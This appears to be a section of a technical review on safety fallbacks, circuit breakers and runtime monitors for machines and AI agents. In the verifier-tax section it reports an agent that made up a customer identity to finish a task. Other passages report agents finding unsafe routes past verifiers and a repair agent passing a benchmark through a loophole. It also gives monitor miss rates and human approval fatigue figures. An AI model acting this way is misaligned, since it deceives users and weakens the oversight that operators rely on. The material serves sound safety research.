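A large machine may have separate controllers for planning a route and following it, each with its own fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows that proving each controller safe separately is not enough. Its example is a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it visited.

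Suppose the rover leaves a station with 100 units of energy. If the return trip never uses more energy than the trip out, the planner can wait until the rover has used almost 50 units before turning back. But only the fallback navigation controller guarantees that limit on the return trip. The advanced controller might take a longer route and drain the battery on the way. So when the planner switches, it must force navigation to switch too, which Phan and colleagues call coordinated switching.

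They prove such properties by giving each component a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. If navigation guarantees *p*, and the planner guarantees *q* whenever *p* holds, the two together guarantee *q*. In the example, *p* is the limit on the energy for the return trip and *q* is that the battery never runs out. Engineers can then check each component separately instead of searching through every combined state of the rover.

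Different fallbacks can also require conflicting actions, for example when a drone is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the drone might fly out of bounds to avoid the ground. A single fallback that accounts for both limits can find a better maneuver, but it is more expensive to build and takes longer to develop.

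ASTM International, a standards organization, published F3269, the first standard for this kind of protection in unmanned aircraft. It follows the Simplex design and covers aircraft with several fallbacks. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a second version also allowed for designs that adjust a command instead of replacing the controller. This protection appeals to manufacturers because it might let them certify an aircraft with a neural network on board without having to meet traditional standards for the network itself.

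### Correcting a command gradually

A switch does nothing until the last moment and then applies the fallback in full. In the braking example, passengers would feel no change at 46 m and full braking shortly afterwards. The alternative is a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires.

For the braking car, let *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully now. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

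d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

With a large margin, almost any command is acceptable. As *h* approaches zero, the margin may shrink only very slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The constant *k* sets how early the filter begins to intervene. For this car, the condition limits the acceleration to at most *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1). If *k* is 1 per second, the limits at 20 m/s on a dry road are:

| Gap | Acceleration allowed with a switch | Acceleration allowed with a filter |
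|---|---|---|
| 70 m | Up to 2 m/s² | Up to 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | Up to 2 m/s² | None |
| 50 m | Up to 2 m/s² | Must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 45 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² | Must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

The filter picks the allowed command closest to the one the advanced controller requested. At 50 m, it changes a request to accelerate into braking at 2.5 m/s², but leaves a request to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. Control is never handed over, so there is no chatter between two controllers, but the filter starts to intervene earlier than the switch does.

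The filter also takes more mathematics and computing, because it has to solve a small optimization problem at every step and the engineer must prove that an allowed command always exists. If the calculation finds none, the machine still needs a fallback. The formula above treats time as continuous, so a filter that acts every 0.2 seconds needs an additional margin. On a wet road, *b* is equally wrong for the filter and the switch.

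### ACAS X: checking a table against a theorem

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft, advises pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. Its advice comes from a table that engineers computed in advance. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* explains that they gave a large penalty to near collisions and a small one to each piece of advice, then calculated which action has the best expected result in each situation. Such a table can be very good on average and still give bad advice in rare cases.

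In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions in which a given piece of advice is safe. Their hybrid model combines separate decisions, such as new advice, with continuous motion. Each aircraft has a protected zone shaped like a hockey puck that extends 100 feet above and below it, and another aircraft inside that zone counts as a near collision.

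Let *L* be the condition that the current advice is safe to follow from now on, with no further advice. In simplified form, it requires that whenever the planes are within the puck's radius of each other horizontally, they are more than 100 feet apart vertically. The theorem has the form

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\*] *nocol*

The part in square brackets is a program. The formula means that if a run of this program starts safely, it never contains a near collision. In each round, the system either gives new advice or keeps the old (*skip*). The pilot then accelerates in line with the advice, and the planes move. The star means that the round can repeat any number of times.

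The test ?*L* keeps only those runs in which any new advice is safe. The theorem therefore shows that the planes stay apart if the advice is safe, but not that ACAS X gives safe advice. To check this, the researchers compared their safe regions exhaustively with the table. They proved parts of the table safe, but also found counterexamples in which following the table's advice could end in a near collision.

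A mismatch with *L* does not always mean that the planes would collide, because *L* requires the current advice to be sufficient by itself, whereas ACAS X can change its advice as the planes get closer. Developers therefore have to examine each counterexample, but the comparison gave them specific situations to check, which a low average collision rate would not have done.

The comparison also needed *L* in a form that a computer can check quickly. The version that is easiest to prove refers to every future moment, so the table uses an explicit formula without time in it. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method for deriving such formulas automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how the safety proof for the first version carries over to the explicit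 one, so engineers do not have to prove the system safe again.

The original model assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction. Suppose it is 12,000 feet ahead at the same height, the planes are closing at 800 feet per second, and the puck has a radius of 500 feet. They come within that radius after about 14.4 seconds. A pilot who follows advice to climb at 25 feet per second gains 100 feet of separation in four seconds, so the advice is safe if the climb starts within about 10 seconds. If the other pilot starts climbing at the same time and rate, the planes stay at the same height and the advice fails.

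Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) call the constant-velocity assumption rigid and replace the hybrid model with a hybrid game. The other aircraft becomes a player that can make its own maneuvers, and a proof must show that the advice works against every maneuver the game allows.

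## Probabilistic models: how a breaker's settings change the outcome

A proof covers every possible run, but it doesn't show how likely each run is or how long it takes. The four proved properties of the breaker's decision function hold whether the cooldown lasts ten milliseconds or ten days. A ten-millisecond cooldown hardly protects a failing service, and a ten-day one turns a brief network fault into a long outage. To compare settings, an engineer has to add numbers to the model, such as the service's failure rate and repair time.

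### What a probabilistic model computes

PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can analyse continuous-time Markov chains. Such a chain has states and steps between them, and each step has a rate. A step with rate *r* happens after a random delay that averages 1/*r*, and the chance that it happens within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). If several steps are possible, the one with the shortest delay happens. PRISM calculates expected times and probabilities over all paths, weighting each path by its probability.

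Suppose a service has failed, its repair time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 time units, and a breaker probes it after each cooldown of *C* units until a probe succeeds. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, an outage that has already lasted 40 units has the same expected time remaining as a new one. Each probe therefore has the same chance of success, *p* = 1 − e^(−*C*/50). If probes take no time, the first success comes after *C*/*p* units on average.

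| Cooldown | Chance that a probe succeeds | Average number of failed probes | Average time until a probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4.5 | 55 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.0 | 61 |
| 40 | 55% | 0.8 | 73 |

The repair takes 50 of those units. The 10-unit cooldown wastes about 5 units on top of that, and the 40-unit cooldown about 23. The longer cooldown avoids fewer than four of the failed probes that occur with the shorter one.

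### Four ways to call an unreliable service

In 2020, Mendonça and colleagues used PRISM to compare whole designs. In their model, one client has to complete 100 successful calls to one service. The service takes 5 time units on average to answer and fails after every ten requests, so the mean time between failures is 50. They varied its availability, the share of time it works, from 0.5 to 1.0, and derived the average repair time from it:

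repair time = (1/availability − 1) × time between failures

At an availability of 0.5, this gives (2 − 1) × 50 = 50 units. At 0.9 it gives about 5.6.

They analysed four designs:

- The client repeats a failed call immediately.
- The client waits before each retry, with delays that grow up to a maximum of 10, 20 or 40 units.
- A breaker with a fixed cooldown trips after two failures in a row and closes after two successes.
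- A similar breaker doubles its cooldown, up to a maximum, each time it has to reopen.

For each design, PRISM computed the expected total time and the expected time the client spends holding network resources while it connects or waits for a reply.

The breakers did best with the shortest cooldowns, up to 10 units. These added less than 5 percent to the total time compared with immediate retries, and they considerably reduced the time resources were held when availability was low or moderate. The fixed 40-unit cooldown was by far the slowest setting and reduced the holding time only slightly more than the shorter cooldowns. Retrying with growing delays reduced the holding time by over 30 percent, but even its best setting took longer overall than the best breakers.

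The published settings also imply some false trips. A call times out after 10 units, twice the average response time. Because response times in the model are random, about 14 percent of calls to a healthy service take longer than that. Two timeouts in a row trip the breaker, so a service that never failed would still trip it once or twice in 100 calls.

Mendonça and colleagues note that their model has only one client and one service and ignores network faults and delays, and that they did not check the results on a real system. The model's repair time also doesn't depend on how many requests the service receives, so the model leaves out the relief that a long cooldown gives an overloaded service. The advice to keep cooldowns short is therefore less reliable when the fault is overload.

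Later models of overload caused by many clients retrying use the same kind of chain but fit it to data. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) found in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that this fitting was crucial for precise predictions. In their example, fitting changed the model's timeout from the configured 9 seconds to 10.54 seconds.

Members of the PRISM group have since moved to experiments. In *Avaliação de Desempenho de Dois Padrões de Resiliência para Microsserviços*, Costa, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured retries and breakers in two real libraries. In *ResilienceBench-Operator*, Aderaldo and Mendonça (2026) built a tool that runs such tests inside a working application, although their experiment varied only the retry settings.

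### Breakers that share bad news

Several agents often call the same service, each with its own breaker. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker (2022) simulated 100 clients whose breakers stop retries but let first attempts through. The breakers began to trip at about half the expected failure rate, because each client judged the service from its own small sample of calls.

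Suppose a breaker trips at 50 percent failures and the service is failing 25 percent of calls. The chance of at least five failures in a sample of 10 calls is about 8 percent, but the chance of at least 50 in a sample of 100 is less than one in a million. Brooker found that dividing the same traffic among more clients made the breakers trip too early. Sharing state between clients would help, but the clients would have to find and communicate with each other.

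In 2022, Palliwar and Pinisetty proposed a way to do this in *Using Gossip Enabled Distributed Circuit Breaking for Improving Resiliency of Distributed Systems*. Every 4 time units, each client sends its information about the group to two other clients chosen at random. Each client's breaker has an extra state, suspicion, which it enters after two timeouts in the last ten calls. If most of the clients it has recent information about are also in suspicion or have tripped, the breaker opens immediately. Otherwise it opens at the ordinary threshold of six timeouts.

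A client's breaker opens only after that client has encountered failures itself. If failure counts are pooled, one faulty agent can trip every client's breaker, but it cannot do so here.

They used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to compare this design with ordinary breakers and with no breakers. UPPAAL estimated the averages from 500 simulated runs of each system. Five of eight clients were active at any time, and together they had to complete 500 requests to a service with repeated outages of 250 time units.

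The gossiping breakers produced fewer timeouts than ordinary ones, in practically the same total time. Each timeout takes 25 time units, so a client takes about 100 units to go from two timeouts to six. That is long enough for 25 rounds of gossip, so an early trip can spare each client up to four timeouts per outage.

The equal total time is weaker evidence about the design, because the clients in the model keep the service busy whenever it is available. The total is therefore roughly the working time plus the outage time, whatever the breakers do. At an availability of 0.4, the total consists of 2,000 units of work and 3,000 of outage.

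The design adds network traffic, and its advantage shrinks if clients gossip less often. The clients must also be able to reach each other directly, which some networks prevent. Palliwar and Pinisetty designed the protocol to handle a network that splits into parts, but they did not model such a split among the clients. They also did not determine how well the protocol works with many clients.

### Choosing the settings

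Many developers still set thresholds by hand. The breaker in *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that share access to a language model, trips by default when half of the last 20 requests fail, then waits 10 seconds and sends one probe. These defaults are reasonable, but the best settings depend on the fault.

Barot and Borkhatariya (2026), in *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, tried to learn the settings during operation. Every minute, their program chose one of 30 combinations of breaker, retry and concurrency settings for Resilience4j. Sixteen of the combinations had breakers so strict that more than half of all requests failed in at least one test scenario, and the program kept trying them. On the score it was using, the program did worse than a fixed default in three of the four scenarios where improvement was possible.

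Barot and Borkhatariya then removed every breaker that had a failure threshold below 45 percent or counted calls within the 500-millisecond target as slow, which left 14 combinations of settings. They also capped the penalty for a bad minute and made the program wait before retrying settings that had done poorly. The new version scored better than the default in all four scenarios. A simpler learning method with the same 14 combinations did about as well, so most of the benefit came from restricting the combinations. They chose the 45 percent rule after seeing results from the same scenarios, so it still needs testing on other services.

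A better score did not always mean fewer failed requests:

| Scenario | Requests that failed with the default | Requests that failed with the restricted learner |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent errors, no added delay | 32.5% | 9.4% |
| 10 percent errors, 200 ms delay | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Alternating delays of 0 and 500 ms | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The default made users wait for retries, and the score penalized those delays heavily. A slow answer might well be better than a fast error for an agent working overnight.

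Their first results had looked much better but were wrong. The program gave failure thresholds as fractions, but Resilience4j expects percentages, so the library read 0.5 as half of one percent and each breaker tripped at the first error. The program also recorded only the calls that got past the breaker, so in one scenario it reported an error rate of 0.1 percent while 94.5 percent of users' requests failed. Proving the breaker's decision function correct would not have revealed either mistake.

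Adaptive thresholds can also keep a trigger from firing when it should. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a trigger was meant to fire when an agent's load exceeded the 95th percentile of past values. The program kept recalculating that percentile, so during a long overload the threshold rose with the load and the trigger never fired. The fix was to calculate the percentile once, during the first 20 time steps, and keep it fixed after that.

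*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested how many times an agent stuck in a loop should repeat itself before a larger model is brought in for two steps. Waiting for two repetitions instead of one gave the same success rate on three benchmarks, with 17 percent fewer requests to the larger model. Waiting for three lowered success and used more requests. The test used only 20 tasks from each benchmark, so the best number could easily differ elsewhere.

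A breaker that relies on a poor signal will work badly at any threshold. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) examined a "frustration" score for coding agents, which ran from 0 to 1 and was meant to show when to intervene. In all five trial runs, the score passed the limit of 0.7 between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed above it. A higher limit would only have delayed the trip. A good threshold also does little for a breaker that covers too much or too little of the system.

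A language model can also decide when to isolate failing servers. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), the best configuration cut the errors that clients saw by about 97 percent compared with fixed settings. Models with fewer than about 3 billion active parameters were unreliable and could do worse than no controller. Even the capable models needed a guardrail against overreacting.

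### Predicting an agent's next mistake

The chains so far describe a service that fails. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a chain of the agent's own behavior by counting how often the agent moves between a few simplified states. In its household example, 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", so that move gets a probability of about 17 percent. PRISM then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and the monitor trips if this falls below a threshold. Dantas and colleagues found no other work on probabilistic safety among the 38 studies they reviewed.

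Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks:

| Response to a trip | Safety threshold | Unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Raising the threshold for halting from 0.5 to 0.7 removed about three quarters of the remaining unsafe behavior but halved the number of completed tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the unsafe acts would do. In simulated driving, the monitor raised false alarms in none of the safe scenarios at a threshold of 0.3, in 75 percent at 0.5 and in all of them at 0.7. A threshold that works for one task may therefore be useless for another.

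The probabilities are also less certain than they look. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but their formal accuracy guarantee would require at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. Each chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current simplified state. Unless that state records past attempts, the chain treats an agent that has failed at a step five times the same as one trying it for the first time.

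### When most trips are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false trips if faults are rare. Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is faulty, and the monitor catches 99 percent of faulty steps and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of good ones. In a million steps:

| | Steps | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 99 |
| Good | 999,900 | About 5,000 |

Only 99 of about 5,100 trips are real, or 1.9 percent. In general, if a share *q* of steps is faulty, the monitor catches a share *d* of those and it flags a share *f* of good steps, then

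share of trips that are real = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Catching every fault would barely change the share of trips that are real. For half the trips to be real, the monitor could flag only about 1 good step in 10,000, one fiftieth of its current rate. If 1 step in 100 were faulty, two thirds of the same monitor's trips would be real.

These rates are realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 percent of 52 actions known to be overreaching. At those rates, if 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2 percent of the monitor's blocks would be justified.

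A breaker can be worth using even when few of its trips are real. With the numbers in the table, this holds if an uncaught fault is more than about 50 times as harmful as a needless stop. But at a false-trip rate of 0.5 percent per step, a harmless task of 200 steps has about a 63 percent chance of at least one false trip. If every trip ended the task, most long tasks would never finish.

An automatic reset solves this for the 98 percent of trips that are false, but it also releases the agent after the other 2 percent. A probe can show whether a failed service has recovered, but probing a dangerous action means taking it, and waiting 30 seconds doesn't make it safer. Anthropic therefore keeps the flagged action blocked and lets the agent look for another route, so a false trip usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.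 If 0.4 percent of its actions were blocked, a harmless agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average.

A second check before the stop also helps. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 5,100 trips in the example, it would confirm 98 real ones and about 25 false ones, so 80 percent of the confirmed trips would be real. This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both use similar AI models. The second stage of Anthropic's two-stage monitor reduces false blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of good actions, but it raises the share of overreaching actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

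Asking a person to judge every trip may remove much of the protection. In the example, they would see about 50 false alarms for each real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6 percent, people reviewing the breaker's trips would stop only about 13 of the 99 faults it had caught.

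The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and they saw prompts for routine actions rather than alarms. People also seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3 percent of its requests to perform a single action.

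## Experiments: misplaced breakers, agents that quit and agents that undo changes

Engineers can test a breaker or an agent by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and comparing the result with a run that had no fault. If nothing else differs between the two runs, the fault explains any difference in the results. Unlike a proof about a model, this tests the real program, including the parts nobody modelled, but only against the faults that someone thought to inject.

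### A breaker that covers too much

The food delivery company DoorDash runs more than 500 services and relies heavily on breakers. Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Method Overloading the Circuit*, drew on its experience to classify breaker designs by where developers install them:

| Where the breaker sits | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Around one call in the code | Only that call, but the developer has to count failures by hand |
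| On a function that makes calls | Every call that goes through the function |
| On the client, the object a program uses to reach another service | Every call that uses the client |
| In the network layer | Traffic between services, with no changes to their code |

A shared library can also install breakers automatically. Developers then can't forget to add one, but they may not know it is there when they change the code around it.

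In the study's main example, an order service asks a payment service to create, update and cancel payments. To avoid repeating code, a developer sends all three requests through one helper function and puts a breaker on it. Then a bug in the payment service makes every cancellation fail.

Suppose the breaker trips at a 50 percent failure rate, and the last 50 calls were 10 creations, 10 updates and 30 cancellations. Only the cancellations failed, so the failure rate is 60 percent. The breaker trips and customers can no longer place or change orders, although both functions work. If only 5 of the 50 calls had been cancellations, the failure rate would have been 10 percent and the breaker would not have tripped, even though every cancellation failed. Its decision function can satisfy every property proved earlier in both cases, because those properties do not cover which calls share a breaker.

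The developer can fix this by writing a separate function for each kind of request, each with its own breaker. This goes against the usual advice to avoid duplicate code, and a later change can undo it. DoorDash once had a bug that affected one type of order but stopped cancellations for every type. Meiklejohn and colleagues list six ways to add takeout orders to a delivery service. If the breaker is on the function that makes the call, only one of the six keeps a takeout bug from also blocking delivery cancellations.

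They propose two new designs. A path-sensitive breaker keeps a separate count for each route by which a request arrives, which works if takeout and delivery orders enter through different functions. A context-sensitive breaker also separates requests by their contents, such as the order type, so it works even if both kinds of order share all their code. Someone has to choose which contents matter, because a breaker that kept a separate count for each customer would rarely record enough failures to trip.

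The evidence for the problem is good because it comes from real outages and from small example programs that anyone can inspect. The researchers neither built nor measured the two designs they propose. Finer breakers would also detect failures more slowly, since each would monitor fewer calls, and the researchers leave open how much more slowly.

Breakers at DoorDash also tripped falsely for other reasons. A web crawler sent malformed requests, which an internal service correctly rejected. The next service turned the rejection into a general server error. A breaker further up counted these errors and eventually cut off ordinary users. In another case, a service called four others at once and cancelled the remaining calls when the first one failed. The breaker for one of the other services counted the cancellations as failures and opened, although that service had never received a request.

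### Testing a breaker with injected faults

A fault injection tool can intercept a call between two services and return an error in place of the real answer. For the order service, a test could run as follows:

1. Send a normal mix of requests and check that they all succeed.
2. Make every cancellation fail, but leave creations and updates alone.
3. Check that the breaker starts to refuse cancellations and still permits the other two.
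4. Remove the fault and check that cancellations resume after the cooldown.

The breaker on the helper function fails at step 3. If the tester had taken down the whole payment service instead, refusing all three kinds of request would have been correct, and the misplaced breaker would have passed.

The tool Gremlin can check whether an open breaker blocks exactly the calls it should, if someone specifies which calls those are. DoorDash extended another tool, Filibuster, to test whether a particular breaker opens and closes as configured. Meiklejohn and colleagues did not yet know how to specify that an opening breaker must not harm the rest of the system. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies fault injection to AI agents, using adjustable sets of faults that imitate production failures.

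### Agents that may quit

Developers can also ask the model to act as its own breaker. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The tasks leave out important details, and the environment is designed to make mistakes likely. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

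Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could take a safe action or safely find out more. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. A safety score of 3 means almost no chance of harm, and 0 means severe harm is likely.

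Merely allowing the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. Telling it when it must quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results for five of the models show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Safety, first and third instructions | Helpfulness, first and third instructions | Tasks quit under the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
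| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |

The average loss of helpfulness was small, but the results differed between proprietary and open-weight models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points of safety and lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only about 0.15 points of safety and became slightly more helpful, and most of them rarely quit.

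Part of the safety gain follows from the scoring, because an agent that quits before doing anything risky scores 3. The small loss in helpfulness also depends on the tasks, because an agent that guesses which address to use isn't very helpful either. All the tasks were designed to be risky, so the study does not measure false trips, in which the same instructions would make an agent abandon harmless work. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a coarse response and that asking the user a question would often be better.

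### What an agent does after a block

When a harness blocks an unsafe action, the agent still has an unfinished task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens next in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent must follow rules such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. Two fairly small open-weight models each attempted 165 tasks three times in each of three designs, 2,970 runs in total.

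In the strictest design, a verifier checked each proposed action against the rules before the action took effect. The verifier was the same model as the agent, with different instructions. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after two rejections in a row, its next proposal took effect even if the verifier rejected it too.

Sah and colleagues report that verifiers intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. They call the overhead of checking the "verifier tax".

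| Model and setting | Completed without a verifier | Completed safely without a verifier | Completed with the strictest verifier | Completed safely with the strictest verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

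A block stops one action but doesn't change the agent's reason for choosing it. To finish safely, the agent has to understand the block and find a permitted route to the same goal. If it can't, it may repeat itself until the task times out, or find an unsafe route that the verifier doesn't recognize. A long task can involve several blocks, and if an agent recovers from each one half the time, it gets past three in one run out of eight.

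Many of the unsafe routes involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The test system accepted this, and the agent completed the task on the wrong person's authority. A verifier that only reads text can easily miss made-up identifiers. Sah and colleagues suggest that the harness should check whether each identifier appeared earlier in the session. That rule is simple enough for an engineer to prove properties of it, unlike a model's judgment.

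Safe completion was already at most 2.6 percent without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or raised it slightly, so the table does not show that blocking reduced safe completion. In the two designs with a verifier, runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for runs with neither. The clearest drawback was the extra computing, since designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

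The 94 percent figure is also hard to interpret. It is the highest value, for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, and the paper calls it a share of forbidden actions in one place and a share of runs in another. An audit found made-up identifiers in 93.7 percent of that model's runs there, so the verifiers must have missed many of them. Letting the third proposal through explains little of this, because only 28 runs reached that limit.

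Dantas and colleagues consider the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their review, but note that it comes from this one study and needs independent replication. The household tests of ProbGuard, described earlier, showed a related pattern. Stricter halting prevented more unsafe behavior but left more tasks unfinished. Those tests used a different kind of monitor, so they support the general mechanism but not these percentages. Larger models may recover from blocks more often.

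### Repairs that the agent must be able to undo

An agent that repairs a live service can make the fault worse, and its next attempt then starts from a worse position. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair cloud faults under a rule meant to prevent this, which they call transactional no-regression. They define the severity of a state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

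where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service agreements, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A system that is completely down has infinite severity. Each repair attempt has at most 20 commands and follows three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state, *s*₀.
2. The repair agent runs its commands, which lead to a new state, *s*₁.
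3. If the system is not down and μ(*s*₁) ≤ μ(*s*₀), the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent restores *s*₀.

Let *b* be the severity when STRATUS first detects the fault. The theorem is that severity never exceeds *b* between attempts. This is true at the start, and it stays true because a successful attempt can't raise the severity, a failed one returns the system to its previous state, and read-only agents change nothing.

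The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that each attempt has a limited length, and that undoing an attempt restores the exact state before it, even if the attempt brought the whole system down. If *U* is the undo operation, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the states before and after the attempt, the last assumption is *U*(*s*₁) = *s*₀.

To make this assumption plausible, STRATUS records its changes and undoes them in reverse order. It refuses commands it cannot reverse, and replaces some with reversible ones, such as by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is not practical for every change, especially inside applications or outside the system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability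 it examined, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a bad version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers are affected by the higher severity in the meantime. The proof assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents only read, but a real outage can spread even when no one changes anything. If a repair corrupts records without setting off an alert, μ does not rise and STRATUS keeps the change.

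Chen and colleagues tested the system on two collections of simulated cloud faults. With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab, or 69.2 percent, compared with 46.2 percent for the next best agent. In ITBench it fixed 9 of 18, compared with 9.2 percent for that benchmark's own agent. They then removed parts of the design and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

| Version | Problems fixed | Average time per problem |
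|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |

This is fairly direct evidence that undoing helps, because the versions used the same model on the same problems. Retrying from the damaged state fixed only one more problem than not retrying. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because there were only 13 problems.

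The ITBench result is weaker because, in eight problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failed components. The injected fault did not return because the injection tool no longer recognized the restarted components. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk, so those successes are little evidence that STRATUS can make real repairs.

### Newer and harder tests

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to avoid such loopholes by hiding its fault injector from the agents and injecting actual defects instead of symptoms. The researchers tested STRATUS, running on a newer model, and two general coding agents on 90 problems. They repeated the tests with distractions, such as brief network delays unrelated to the fault.

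| Agent | Problems repaired | Problems repaired, with distractions |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS ranking first in the tests without distractions. But STRATUS led Claude Code, which used the same model, by only three points in those tests, and trailed it by 15 points in the tests with distractions. One possible reason is that an unrelated alert during a good repair raises the measured severity, so STRATUS undoes the repair. That would be a false trip of the undo rule, but Clark and colleagues did not test this explanation.

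Undoing changes also lets an agent succeed by trial and error. When STRATUS misdiagnosed a fault, it still repaired 61.5 percent of the problems that included no distractions, after an average of 3.8 attempts. Such a repair may remove the symptoms without the agent or its operators learning what went wrong.

All three agents did much worse on 13 problems involving kinds of failure that the older benchmarks had not covered. Without distractions, STRATUS both diagnosed and repaired 63.7 percent of the problems taken from older benchmarks and 17.9 percent of the new ones. The figures for Claude Code were 60.8 and 28.2 percent. When the researchers made a disk return occasional read errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

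Another new problem combined a 50-millisecond timeout with up to 30 retries per call. A brief overload then set off so many retries that the service stayed overloaded after the original cause was gone, the situation breakers exist to prevent. No agent identified both interacting causes in problems of this type.

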